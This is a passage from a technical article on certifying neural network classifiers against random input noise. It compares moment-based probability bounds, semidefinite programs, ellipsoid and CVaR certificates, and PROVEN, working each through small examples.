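| x₁ and x₂ differ by 6 or more, either way | (x₁ − x₂)² / 36 | 1/9 |
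| Mahalanobis distance of 3 or more | (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / 9 | 2/9 |

The two-way case is the original network, which has a guarantee of 8/9. Adding Cantelli's bounds for the two directions would give a failure bound of 2/10, nearly twice the true worst case of 1/9. The sum is too large because no distribution in the moment set can reach Cantelli's bound in both directions at once. A single quadratic covering both directions gives the exact value of 1/9.

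Finding the quadratic that gives the lowest upper bound on the failure probability is the **dual** of finding the distribution with the highest failure probability. In general, the best bound from a dual problem can be higher than any value the original problem can reach. Isii and Karlin showed around 1960 that, under mild conditions, the two values are equal here.

A worst-case distribution can place probability only where the best quadratic equals 1 inside the unsafe region or 0 outside it. Probability anywhere else would make the quadratic's average larger than the failure probability. In the first row of the table, the quadratic is 1 where x₁ − x₂ = 6 and 0 where x₁ − x₂ = −2/3, the two differences that occurred in the edge detector's worst case.

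Isii's formulation has a finite number of unknowns but an infinite number of conditions, one for every input x, and is usually too hard to solve. Vandenberghe and colleagues identified an important case in which it becomes a semidefinite program. Suppose that an input is safe when it satisfies k quadratic inequalities,

xᵀAᵢx + 2bᵢᵀx + cᵢ < 0 for i = 1, …, k.

Linear inequalities are included, with Aᵢ = 0. The program has the unknowns P, q, s and one multiplier τᵢ per inequality:

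maximise 1 − tr(PΣ) − μᵀPμ − 2qᵀμ − s

subject to

[P q; qᵀ s] ⪰ 0,

[P − τᵢAᵢ, q − τᵢbᵢ; (q − τᵢbᵢ)ᵀ, s − 1 − τᵢcᵢ] ⪰ 0 and τᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

where ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The maximum is the highest probability of safety that holds for the whole moment set.

Each constraint has a direct meaning. The first makes h nonnegative everywhere. The second is equivalent to

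h(x) ≥ 1 + τᵢ(xᵀAᵢx + 2bᵢᵀx + cᵢ) for every x.

If x violates the i-th inequality, the bracket is zero or positive, so h(x) is at least 1. An unsafe input violates at least one inequality, so h is at least 1 on the whole unsafe region.

This is the S-procedure from the norm-bounded method of Fazlyab and colleagues. It can lose precision in that method because a single matrix inequality combines many relations between neurons. It loses none here, since each matrix inequality handles only one quadratic condition. Vandenberghe and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is sharp by constructing a distribution that attains or approaches it, even when the safe region isn't convex. In one of their examples, the region lies in the plane and is bounded by three straight lines and two curves. The best lower bound on the probability of being in the region is 0.3992, and the distribution that attains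 it has six points, five of them on the region's boundary.

In simple cases the program can be solved by hand. Suppose x₁ is brighter than x₂ by 2 on average, which is small enough to count as flat, and the noise and the threshold of 6 are unchanged. Selberg's inequality, which Vandenberghe and colleagues derive from their program, then guarantees the right answer with probability at least 0.8. Cantelli's inequality for the nearer threshold alone, with m = 4 and v = 4, gives the same figure. The farther threshold doesn't matter because the worst distribution for the nearer one puts no probability near it.

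Engineers had uses for such bounds before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *Semidefinite Programming and Multivariate Chebyshev Bounds*, Comanor, Vandenberghe and Boyd bound the share of manufactured parts that meet their specification when only the mean and covariance of the production errors are known. They also bound how reliably a radio receiver tells several signals apart under noise, a problem similar to classification. *Generalized Chebyshev Inequalities and Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe, 2002) gives an example with seven possible signals, where the guaranteed probability of recognising one of them is only 0.205 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate.

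Using only two moments also makes the bound easier to compute. Bertsimas and Popescu show that the sharp bound can be computed in polynomial time from a mean and a covariance if the unsafe region is a union of a moderate number of separate convex pieces. The problem becomes NP-hard in general with third or higher moments, or with two moments and the requirement that inputs be nonnegative, as pixel brightness is. Leaving out higher moments or nonnegativity is safe because it only enlarges the set of distributions, but the bound may be weaker than one that used this information.

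### When the moment set and an ellipsoid agree

For a linear margin, the guarantee over the moment set turns out to be a norm-bounded guarantee in disguise. By Cantelli's inequality and the distribution that attains it, the failure probability stays at or below α over the whole set exactly when v/(v + m²) ≤ α. Solving for m gives

m ≥ κ√v, with κ = √((1 − α)/α).

The inputs at a Mahalanobis distance below r form an ellipsoid, and by the earlier weighted-norm result, all of them are safe exactly when m ≥ r√v. When r = κ, this is the same as the condition for the moment set. An analyst can therefore obtain a 95% guarantee for every distribution in the moment set by using existing norm-bounded tools to check an ellipsoid of radius √19, or about 4.36.

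The radius does not depend on the number of inputs, because a linear margin responds to the noise in a single direction and the ellipsoid only has to reach far enough in that direction. It can do so while containing hardly any of the noisy versions of an image. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 independent Gaussian errors, the typical Mahalanobis distance is about 55, while the ellipsoid's radius is 4.36.

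The same translation works if the noise is Gaussian, with a smaller radius.

| Allowed failure probability | Radius for the moment set | Radius for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |
| one in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 |

When the allowed failure probability is 5% or 10%, not knowing the shape of the noise multiplies the radius by two or three. At one in a million, it multiplies the radius by more than 200, to about a thousand standard deviations, and few margins are that wide. A mean and a covariance are therefore a reasonable basis for a guarantee that tolerates occasional errors, but a very poor one for a guarantee that must almost never fail.

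Optimisation researchers have long relied on this equivalence. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, applied the worst-case view to investment, where a portfolio's return is a linear function of its assets' uncertain returns. The condition m ≥ κ√v is convenient because it is a **second-order cone constraint**, which solvers handle faster than a semidefinite constraint. Zhang, Jiang and Shen (2016), in *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information*, used such constraints to give an exact reformulation of problems with yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

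An early use of this assumption in classification was the minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues introduced for two-class problems in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002). They assume a mean and a covariance for each class and choose the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions with those moments. Geometrically, an ellipsoid grows around each mean, at the same rate in standard deviations, until the two touch. The boundary passes between them at the point of contact. If they touch at a radius of κ standard deviations, each class has a guaranteed accuracy of κ²/(1 + κ²).

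*Minimax Probability Machine*, a shorter paper by the same four researchers (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues), compares this guarantee with accuracy on held-out data. The table draws on its results, which are percentages averaged over 50 random divisions of the data.

| Data set | Guaranteed accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 97.2 |
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2 | 96.0 |
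| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 85.4 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 73.8 |

The measured accuracy is always higher than the guaranteed accuracy, as it should be, but the gap varies a lot. For the diabetes data, the guaranteed accuracy is below 50%. The researchers also had to estimate the moments from the training data, and they left open how errors in those estimates matter.

They observe that if the two classes are Gaussian, the best boundary by the same criterion is the same line, and only the guaranteed accuracy changes. A designer can therefore assume only a mean and a covariance without getting a worse classifier, but the accuracy they can guarantee is lower.

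### Why a general network breaks the equivalence

For a network whose margin isn't linear, one direction of the equivalence still holds. Suppose some unsafe input lies at a Mahalanobis distance d below κ. A single point is a convex region, so some distribution in the moment set produces this input with probability 1/(1 + d²), or arbitrarily close to it, which is more than α. A guarantee of at most α over the moment set therefore implies that every input within the ellipsoid of radius κ is safe. This holds for any network, so searching the ellipsoid for unsafe inputs is a quick first test. If an attack finds one at a distance below 4.36, no method can prove a 95% guarantee from the mean and covariance alone.

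The converse is false because a network can fail on many sides of the mean. The two-pixel network is a mild example. It is safe at every Mahalanobis distance below 3, which would mean a failure probability of at most 10% if its margin were linear. But it fails in two opposite directions, so its worst-case failure probability is 1/9, or about 11%.

With more inputs the converse can fail completely. Suppose there are 20 inputs, rescaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. Let the margin be √19 minus the largest absolute value among them, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. The network fails only if the absolute value of some input reaches √19, so every point at a distance below 4.36 is safe. Now suppose the noise sets one randomly chosen input in each image to +√20 or −√20 with equal chance and leaves the others at zero. Each input has mean 0 and variance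 20/20 = 1, and no two are correlated, so this noise belongs to the moment set. The network fails on every image, although the ellipsoid check suggested a failure rate of at most 5%.

Applying Cantelli's inequality directly to the network's margin would avoid the geometry, but it requires the margin's mean and variance, which the input moments don't determine for a nonlinear function. In the two-pixel network, if the difference between the pixels is +2 or −2 with equal chance, the margin is always 4 and the network never fails. If the difference is instead zero in eight images out of nine and otherwise +6 or −6 with equal chance, its mean and variance are unchanged. The margin then has a higher mean, 5.33, but the network fails in one image out of nine.

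The semidefinite program of Vandenberghe and colleagues also gives a sharp bound for nonlinear boundaries, but only if the safe region can be written as a list of quadratic inequalities in the input. Writing a ReLU network's safe region this way runs into the same problem as case splitting, since each neuron can double the number of cases. A common substitute is to limit the worst-case CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* proves that this substitute is exact when the constraint function is concave or quadratic, but a network's margin is generally neither. Certifying a network from two moments therefore requires a relaxation that quadratic functions can handle.

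## Turning a mean and a covariance into a certificate for a network

The sharp bounds for the moment set start from a description of the unsafe inputs, but an analyst certifying a network has a description of the unsafe outputs, and the network's activation functions make it hard to derive one from the other. Control engineers face a similar difficulty with systems that evolve over time. Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, looks for the controller that maximises the probability of staying in a safe set at every step while an opponent picks the worst disturbance distribution from an ambiguity set. When moments define the ambiguity set, Yang can reformulate each step exactly, but the reformulated problem has a separate condition for every possible disturbance. For a large network, nobody can check infinitely many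 conditions exactly, so the methods below replace them with conditions that a computer can check, which gives a weaker bound.

A network with two neurons is enough to compare these methods:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂).

The network's inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, so Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance. An output is safe if it is below 10. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that the output reaches 10 is about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

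Other distributions with the same mean and covariance can produce unsafe inputs far more often. The nearest unsafe input is (5, 5), at a distance of √50, or about 7.07, from the mean. Suppose the input is (5, 5) with probability 1/51, and otherwise is equally likely to be (0.61, −0.81) or (−0.81, 0.61). Up to rounding, this distribution has the required mean and covariance, so no valid bound that uses only those two moments can be below 1/51, or about 2%.

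### Covering the noise with an ellipsoid

In their 2019 paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues begin by enclosing most of the noise. For any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the ellipsoid

E_p = {x : (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p)}

contains the input with probability at least p, where n is the number of inputs. This is the n/r² bound on the region outside an ellipsoid, solved for the radius. They combine it with a lemma about the network: if f maps every point of E_p into the safe set S, then Pr(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ p.

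The proof is short. Whenever X lies in E_p, f(X) lies in S, so

Pr(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ Pr(X ∈ E_p) ≥ p.

The first inequality can be strict, because f may also map inputs outside the ellipsoid into the safe set. The bound counts all of these as failures. On the two-pixel network, this raises the failure bound from 1/9 to 2/9.

Once the analyst has chosen p, the remaining problem is to prove that every point of an ellipsoid is safe. This is the deterministic norm-bounded problem with a weighted norm, so any sound tool for it will work, including bound propagation. If the tool certifies a Mahalanobis radius of r, the failure probability is at most n/r² for every distribution in the moment set. Fazlyab and colleagues formulate the search for the best guarantee as maximising p subject to f(E_p) ⊆ S. Since a larger p gives a larger ellipsoid around the same centre, the analyst can solve this problem by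 trying different radii.

For the two-neuron network the certificate fits on one line. Write yᵢ for max(0, xᵢ), which satisfies yᵢ² = xᵢyᵢ. Expanding the right-hand side then confirms that

10(10 − f(x)) = 50 − x₁² − x₂² + (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (y₁ − 5)² + (y₂ − 5)².

The last four terms are squares, so the output stays below 10 whenever x₁² + x₂² is below 50. The certified l2 radius is 7.07, and it can't be larger because (5, 5) is unsafe. An unsafe input has a squared distance of at least 50 from the origin, which has probability at most 2/50, or 4%.

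The 4% bound is about twice the floor of 1/51 and roughly fifty billion times the Gaussian failure rate. Nearly all of the second gap arises because the bound assumes nothing about the distribution beyond its mean and covariance. For Gaussian noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace n/(1 − p) with a quantile of that distribution. A two-dimensional Gaussian input falls outside the same disc with probability e⁻²⁵, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so assuming Gaussian noise lowers the failure bound from 4% to that value without changing the certificate.

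### An ellipsoid around the outputs

Sometimes the analyst has no safe set to check against and wants to know where the outputs will probably lie. Fazlyab and colleagues then search for the smallest ellipsoid that contains f(E_p). By the lemma, this ellipsoid contains the random output with probability at least p.

They describe the output ellipsoid as the set of y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, where the matrix A and the vector b are unknown. Its volume shrinks as the determinant of A grows, so they minimise −log det A. The constraint is a matrix inequality like the one in their norm-bounded method, but its output matrix contains the products A² and Ab, and a semidefinite constraint must be linear in the unknowns. They use the Schur complement to replace the inequality with an equivalent one for a larger matrix in which A and b appear only linearly. A solver can then find the best A, b and multipliers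 together.

They write μ_y for the centre of the output ellipsoid and Σ_y for the matrix A⁻² that sets its shape, but these aren't the output's mean and covariance. They describe a confidence region, from which the output's moments can't be recovered. On the disc of radius √50, the two-neuron network produces every value from 0 to 10, so the smallest "ellipsoid" is that interval, with μ_y = 5 and Σ_y = 25. With Gaussian noise, the output has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. No distribution in the moment set can raise the mean above 1, since max(0, xᵢ) averages half of |xᵢ| when xᵢ has mean zero, and |xᵢ| averages at most 1.

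For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues apply the result one layer at a time, using each output ellipsoid as the next input ellipsoid. The probability p doesn't fall from layer to layer, because whenever the original input lies in E_p, all the later ellipsoids contain the signal too. But looseness accumulates, since each step replaces the true set of signals with an ellipsoid around it.

For this layer-by-layer version, Fazlyab and colleagues require that no layer be wider than the one before it and that every weight matrix have full rank. A weight matrix that leads to a wider layer turns a solid ellipsoid into a flat one with zero volume. The method needs the inverse of the ellipsoid's matrix, which doesn't exist when the ellipsoid is flat. For networks that don't meet these conditions, they recommend handling all the layers in a single, larger matrix inequality.

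They also tighten the relaxation for neurons that keep the same sign over the whole input region. If a ReLU's input is never negative there, y ≥ z becomes the equation y = z, and its multiplier can take either sign. Interval arithmetic identifies some of these neurons in advance. This refinement helps less with the moment set, because its ellipsoids are large and fewer neurons keep one sign across them. For two inputs and p = 0.95, the two-moment ellipse extends 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, while the Gaussian one extends 2.4.

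The experiment in the 2019 paper used networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The input was Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2. Fazlyab and colleagues computed 95% output ellipsoids and plotted them with 10,000 sampled outputs and the image of the input ellipsoid. The plots show how closely the ellipsoid encloses the outputs of a small network under Gaussian noise. The experiment didn't cover the case where only the mean and covariance are known, in which the input ellipse would have been 2.6 times as wide. The paper also doesn't compute a safety probability for a given safe set, which Fazlyab and colleagues regard as a straightforward extension.

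### Averaging over the worst cases

The ellipsoid guarantee limits how often the network fails but not how badly. An output of 10.1 and an output of 1,000 each count as one failure. Kishida addresses this by limiting an average over the worst cases.

Let L(x) be a loss that is positive when the output is unsafe, such as f(x) − 10. The **conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) of L at level ε is

CVaR_ε(L) = minimum over β of { β + E[max(0, L − β)]/ε }.

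If L has a continuous distribution, this is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases, and the best β is the loss at which that fraction begins. The **worst-case CVaR** is the highest CVaR over all distributions in the moment set. If it is zero or less, the probability of a positive loss is at most ε for every distribution in the set, because the average loss in the worst cases is at least as large as the smallest loss among them.

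For a quadratic loss, L(x) = xᵀΠx + 2θᵀx + ρ, a semidefinite program computes the worst-case CVaR exactly:

minimise β + tr(ΩN)/ε

subject to N ⪰ 0 and N − [Π θ; θᵀ ρ − β] ⪰ 0,

where Ω = [Σ + μμᵀ μ; μᵀ 1] holds the two moments. The unknown matrix N represents a quadratic function of x. The constraints keep it above both zero and L − β, so it never falls below max(0, L − β), and tr(ΩN) is its average. The sharp probability bounds came from a similar search.

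A network's output isn't a quadratic function of its input, so the program doesn't apply to it directly. Kishida's main theorem carries a guarantee from the input to the output. Write v for the input vector x with a 1 appended. The analyst needs

- a matrix P for which the quadratic −vᵀPv has a worst-case CVaR of at most zero,
- a matrix Q of multipliers for the activation functions, and
- a matrix S that expresses the output requirement as a quadratic in x and f(x).

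If these matrices satisfy the inequality from the norm-bounded method,

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

then the output quadratic also has a worst-case CVaR of at most zero.

As in that method, the inequality ensures that the output quadratic can't exceed −vᵀPv for any actual input, so its CVaR can't exceed that of −vᵀPv under any input distribution. Kishida acknowledges that the theorem is essentially the earlier one and takes the same computation to check. The matrices have one row for each input and neuron plus one more, so the method scales poorly, as semidefinite programs do. It also has their flexibility, and Kishida describes how to adapt the activation term to residual and recurrent networks.

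The two-neuron certificate already contains what this theorem needs. Dropping the four squares from it gives

10(f(x) − 10) ≤ x₁² + x₂² − 50 for every x.

At ε = 4%, the right-hand side has a worst-case CVaR of zero, so the average output over the worst 4% of cases is at most 10, whatever the distribution. In the ellipsoid lemma, the same algebra showed only that at most 4% of outputs are unsafe, without bounding the average of those outputs.

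A network can violate this stronger requirement even when its failure rate is acceptable. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* gives an example with one random input ξ, of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the loss max(ξ − 1, 4ξ − 4), which a network with a single ReLU can compute. The loss is positive only if ξ exceeds 1. By Cantelli's inequality this happens at most half the time, so the network meets a failure limit of 1/2. But if ξ is 2 with probability 1/5 and −0.5 otherwise, the loss is 4 or −1.5 and averages 0.7 over the worst half of cases, which violates the CVaR requirement at ε = 1/2.

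A classifier has one loss for each rival class. If the analyst certifies each rival with its own P, the bounds on the failure probabilities add up. With ten classes and ε = 0.2, the nine bounds sum to 1.8 and guarantee nothing. The analyst could give each rival an equal share of the allowed probability, but *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints* warns that this division can be too conservative, especially when many conditions tend to fail together. Using one P for all the rivals avoids the addition, because every margin is then nonnegative wherever the shared quadratic −vᵀPv is zero or less.

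### What the shape of the quadratic is worth

One might hope that a different risk measure would lead to a smaller input set than the confidence ellipsoid. Kishida proves in Lemma 4.1 that it doesn't if the analyst fixes the ellipsoid's shape in advance. With mean zero, the worst-case CVaR of the squared Mahalanobis distance is

tr(Σ⁻¹Σ)/ε = n/ε.

The quadratic xᵀΣ⁻¹x − k therefore meets the CVaR condition exactly when k is at least n/ε. The ellipsoid lemma requires a squared radius of n/(1 − p), which equals n/ε when ε = 1 − p.

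The two methods agree because they share a worst-case distribution, which places probability ε at a squared distance of n/ε from the mean and the rest at the mean. The worst ε fraction of outcomes all lie at the same distance, so their average equals the threshold at which that fraction begins. In Kishida's control example, the two methods therefore produced identical ellipses.

Any improvement must come from changing the shape, which the theorem permits. Let h be any quadratic that is nonnegative everywhere and whose average over the moment set is ε. Setting β = −1 and N to the matrix of h in the program for the worst-case CVaR shows that h − 1 meets the CVaR condition at level ε. The analyst can therefore stretch or shift the ellipsoid h ≤ 1 to fit the network. In the norm-bounded setting, Fazlyab and colleagues already let the solver choose among many quadratics that describe the input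 set, to reduce conservatism for the property in question. Kishida notes that P is typically fixed in practice. For the digit classifier, Kishida first found a P that satisfied the matrix inequality and then checked its CVaR. For a fixed ε, both conditions are linear in P, so a single semidefinite program could impose them.

On the two-neuron network, a good choice is

h(x) = ((x₁ + x₂ + 0.2)/10.2)² + (x₁ − x₂)²/304.

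The function h is at least 1 at every unsafe input, and its average is 2.62%, so the bound on the failure probability drops from 4% to 2.62%. The set h ≤ 1 is an ellipse centred at (−0.1, −0.1). It extends 7.2 towards the nearest failure at (5, 5), about as far as the disc does, and 12.3 in the perpendicular direction, where the unsafe inputs are farther away.

No other quadratic gives a tighter bound to this precision, because a distribution that belongs to the moment set, up to rounding, makes the network fail in 2.62% of cases. That distribution produces (5, 5) in 1.74% of cases, (10, −5.06) and (−5.06, 10) in 0.44% each, and (−0.11, −0.11) otherwise. The program of Vandenberghe and colleagues applies directly and gives the exact answer here because three straight lines bound the safe region, x₁ = 10, x₂ = 10 and x₁ + x₂ = 10.

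For a larger network, the solver has to prove the quadratic inequality from the ReLU relations, which can lose some of the improvement. In this example, replacing 304 with 204 in the formula for h makes the ellipse a little shorter. The equations yᵢ² = xᵢyᵢ are then enough to prove that 5.1(h(x) − 1) ≥ f(x) − 10 for every x. The bound becomes 1/34, or 2.9%, which is still below 4%.

Choosing the shape freely can matter much more when there are many inputs. Suppose that one ReLU takes a weighted sum z of 3,072 inputs, that z has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the output max(0, z) must stay below 10. The nearest failure is 10 standard deviations away, so the fixed ellipsoid bounds the probability of failure by 3,072/100, which is useless because it exceeds 1. The quadratic ((z + 0.1)/10.1)² depends only on the direction that affects the output, and its average is 1/101, which is Cantelli's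 bound. The factor n in the ellipsoid method therefore comes partly from choosing a fixed shape, which guards equally against noise in directions that may not affect the output.

### Starting from a linear bound on the margin

Cantelli's inequality bounds the failure probability of a linear margin with a formula that does not involve the number of inputs, and bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on a network's margin. Combining the two seems natural, and similar methods have been published. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) assume that the noise follows a given distribution and never leaves a norm ball. They bound the margin inside the ball by two linear functions and use the distributions of those functions to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the margin is positive.

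*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives certificates for the margins of language models from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to bounded random quantities, and notes that Chebyshev's or Cantelli's inequality could be used instead. However, its averages come from sampled disturbances, while the moment set provides only the mean and covariance of the input. A limited search found no published method that combines linear bounds with those two moments alone, but one may exist. The derivation below is original and has not been peer reviewed.

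Suppose that bound propagation has shown that

margin(x) ≥ gᵀx + h for every x in a region R,

where h is now a constant. The region is essential, because the upper line for a ReLU holds only while the ReLU's input stays between l and u. Beyond u the ReLU rises above the line, and below l the line becomes negative while the ReLU stays at zero. Lower lines with a slope between 0 and 1 hold everywhere.

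If the network fails, then either the linear bound is zero or less, or the input has left R. With m = gᵀμ + h, which must be positive, and v = gᵀΣg, this gives

Pr(failure) ≤ v/(v + m²) + Pr(X ∉ R).

The second term, the probability of leaving R, depends on the number of inputs n, although the first term does not. If R is an ellipsoid of Mahalanobis radius ρ, the worst-case probability is n/ρ², provided ρ² ≥ n. If the inputs are uncorrelated and R is a box that extends w standard deviations each way, the worst case is n/w². Both values are sharp, so a better estimate of the second term can't lower them. *PROVEN* has no such term because it assumes that the noise stays inside the ball.

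For the two-neuron network, let R be the square in which both inputs lie between −ρ and ρ. The upper line for each ReLU is (xᵢ + ρ)/2, so

margin(x) ≥ 10 − ρ − (x₁ + x₂)/2.

Here m = 10 − ρ and v = 1/2, and the failure bound is

0.5/(0.5 + (10 − ρ)²) + 2/ρ².

A larger square makes the lines looser, which raises the first term, but leaves less of the noise outside, which lowers the second. Their sum is smallest near ρ = 6.2, where the terms are 3.3% and 5.2%. The total of 8.5% is more than twice the 4% from the ellipsoid.

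On a disc of radius ρ, the improved offset from SDP-CROWN tightens the linear bound on the margin by replacing ρ with 0.71ρ. The best radius is then about 8, and the failure bound falls to 5.7%. The disc now includes some unsafe inputs, which this method permits because the Cantelli term accounts for them. The failure bound is still above 4%. It adds the worst-case probabilities of two events, noise leaving the disc and noise inside the disc for which the linear bound fails to prove safety, although no single distribution can produce both at their full probabilities.

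With many inputs, the leaving term dominates. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 uncorrelated values, keeping the term at 1% requires a box that extends 554 standard deviations in each direction. If each value has a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps, that is about 1,100 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Almost any ReLU could be on or off within such a box, and the lines drawn for it would be too loose to be useful.

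A better region would limit the inputs to first-layer neurons instead of the pixel values. The upper lines in the first layer are valid as long as the inputs to those neurons stay within their intervals, and the intervals for later layers follow from the first. R can then be the set of images for which this holds, and the leaving term becomes a sum of one Chebyshev or Cantelli bound per first-layer neuron that needs an upper line. The sum must also include neurons that seem certain to stay on, because unbounded noise can always switch them off. If 20 neurons were included, the sum would have 20 terms, even for a network that reads 3,072 pixels. Convolutional networks for images usually have thousands of first-layer neurons, so for them the sum may be no smaller than before.

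## The case for using more of the distribution

A bound based only on a mean and a covariance must hold even for a camera that produces just three different readings. Critics of moment-based sets argue that engineers usually know enough about their noise to rule out such a camera. Engineers may know that small errors are more common than large ones, or that errors in different pixels are independent. Even without a noise model, an engineer can run the network on recorded noisy images and count the failures.

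Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, argue that if some risk is tolerable, checking the worst input is too conservative for random noise. They cite guidance from the International Organization for Standardization that nothing is absolutely safe and that the goal is tolerable risk. They concede that a high-probability certificate may fail completely against an attacker, and treat random noise and attacks as separate problems.

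### A single peak

The mildest extra assumption is that the noise is **unimodal**, meaning that its distribution has a single peak. Gauss showed in the 1820s how much this helps. If a random quantity has its only peak at its mean, the probability that it deviates by k standard deviations or more is at most

4/(9k²), for k of at least 2/√3, or about 1.15.

This is 4/9 of Chebyshev's two-sided bound. The two-pixel network fails when the difference between the pixels deviates by three standard deviations, so the bound on its failure probability drops from 11.1% to 4.9%.

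The proof relies on the fact that any single-peaked distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that each start at the peak. A uniform distribution from 0 to z has a mean square of z²/3, and if z exceeds a threshold t, a fraction 1 − t/z of it lies beyond t. The failure probability per unit of variance is therefore 3(1 − t/z)/z², which is largest at z = 3t/2, where it equals 4/(9t²). Multiplying this maximum by the variance gives Gauss's bound.

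The worst single-peaked camera has two pixels that agree exactly in 23 images out of 27. In the other four, their difference is spread evenly between −9 and 9, so a third of those images fail. The worst camera in the moment set has the same variance but fails more often, because the difference in every failed image is exactly at the threshold of 6.

Van Parys, Goulart and Kuhn (2016) extended the result to many dimensions in *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming*. They require that the probability density never increase along any line leading away from the centre. A semidefinite program then gives the exact worst-case probability of falling outside a polytope.

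Assuming a single peak may add very little in high dimensions. For the region outside an ellipsoid, the assumption multiplies the two-moment bound n/r² by (2/(n+2))^(2/n), provided r is large enough. The factor is 4/9 for one input and 1/2 for two, so the disc certificate for the two-neuron network improves from 4% to 2%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.995. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a single-peaked distribution can still have nearly all its failures just beyond the threshold. The analyst can keep the factor of 4/9 only if the margin itself is known to have a single peak, which doesn't follow from a single peak in the full input space.

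If the noise has more than one peak, Gauss's bound may not hold. Suppose a glitch makes the two pixels differ by exactly 6 in one image out of nine, in either direction with equal chance, and they agree in the rest. The mean and variance are unchanged, but the network fails on 11.1% of images, more than twice the bound.

### Noise from a known family

*PROVEN* assumes more about the noise and applies that to the linear bounds on the margin that bound propagation produces. Let g_L and g_U be the lower and upper linear bounds over a norm ball. If the noise never leaves the ball, the main theorem gives

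Pr(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ Pr(margin(X) > 0) ≤ Pr(g_U(X) > 0).

This holds because the margin is positive whenever its lower bound is, and its upper bound is positive whenever the margin is. Using these bounds replaces a question about a network with one about a weighted sum of pixel errors, which is much easier to answer.

With few inputs, the distribution of the sum can be computed exactly. Suppose the two-pixel camera reads (52, 50) and each pixel has an independent error spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. The norm-bounded guarantee fails because some inputs within a radius of 2 are misclassified. The linear bound for this box is margin ≥ 1.8 − 0.4(x₁ − x₂), which is positive unless x₁ − x₂ reaches 4.5. The difference is that large in 12.5% of images, so the network is right at least 87.5% of the time (the true figure is 98%).

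For larger inputs, *PROVEN* uses Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the pixel errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε. If the lower bound has coefficients g and a positive value m at the centre of the ball, then

Pr(failure) ≤ exp(−m²/(2ε²‖g‖₂²)).

To keep this probability below 0.01%, m must be at least 4.29 times ε‖g‖₂. The worst-case check requires m to exceed ε‖g‖₁, which can be much larger. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weight, ‖g‖₁ is 28 times ‖g‖₂, and the certified radius for a fixed linear bound is 6.5 times the worst-case radius. The radius is larger because the pixel errors are independent, so they are very unlikely to all be in the harmful direction at once.

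The measured gains are smaller. The abstract of the 2018 preprint of *PROVEN* reports that accepting a 0.01% risk of failure enlarges the certified radius by up to around 75% compared with CROWN. The preprint's results show gains of 78.9% for a network with two layers of 20 neurons and 76.1% for one with two layers of 1,024. On CIFAR-10, its gains over CROWN range from about 5% to 16%. The 2019 ICML version reports the 76.1% gain as a factor of 1.8, from 0.0316 to 0.0556. It also adds convolutional networks, where the largest gain is a factor of 3.5, but the gain is only about 4% for a small residual network and 2% for a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet.

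These figures depend on the worst-case tools of 2018 and 2019, so they are a poor guide to what the same idea would gain today. Loose linear bounds were holding the method back. For the network whose radius grew to 0.0556, raising the allowed failure probability from 0.01% to 95% increases the radius only to 0.0582. Beyond that point, the bounds become too loose for any assumption about the noise to help.

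The proof for the Gaussian version has a gap. The linear bounds may not hold outside the ball, and Gaussian noise always has some chance of landing there. *PROVEN* limits each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the ball's radius so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside. That figure is right for a single pixel, but if the noise is independent across 784 pixels and has the largest permitted standard deviation, all of them stay inside in only 12% of images. The analyst could repair the proof by adding the probability of leaving the ball to the failure bound. To keep this extra term at 0.01%, the radius would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations.

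A bound that assumes independent pixel errors can be far too low when noise shifts whole rows of an image. Suppose a linear margin weights all 784 pixels equally and has a mean of 120, and each pixel's error is +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability to about 0.01%. If each of the 28 rows instead shifts as a whole, the size and symmetry of every pixel's error are unchanged, but the classifier fails on 17% of images. Cantelli's inequality accounts for the shared shifts through the covariance matrix and gives a weak but valid bound of 60%.

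### Closing in on an exact Gaussian probability

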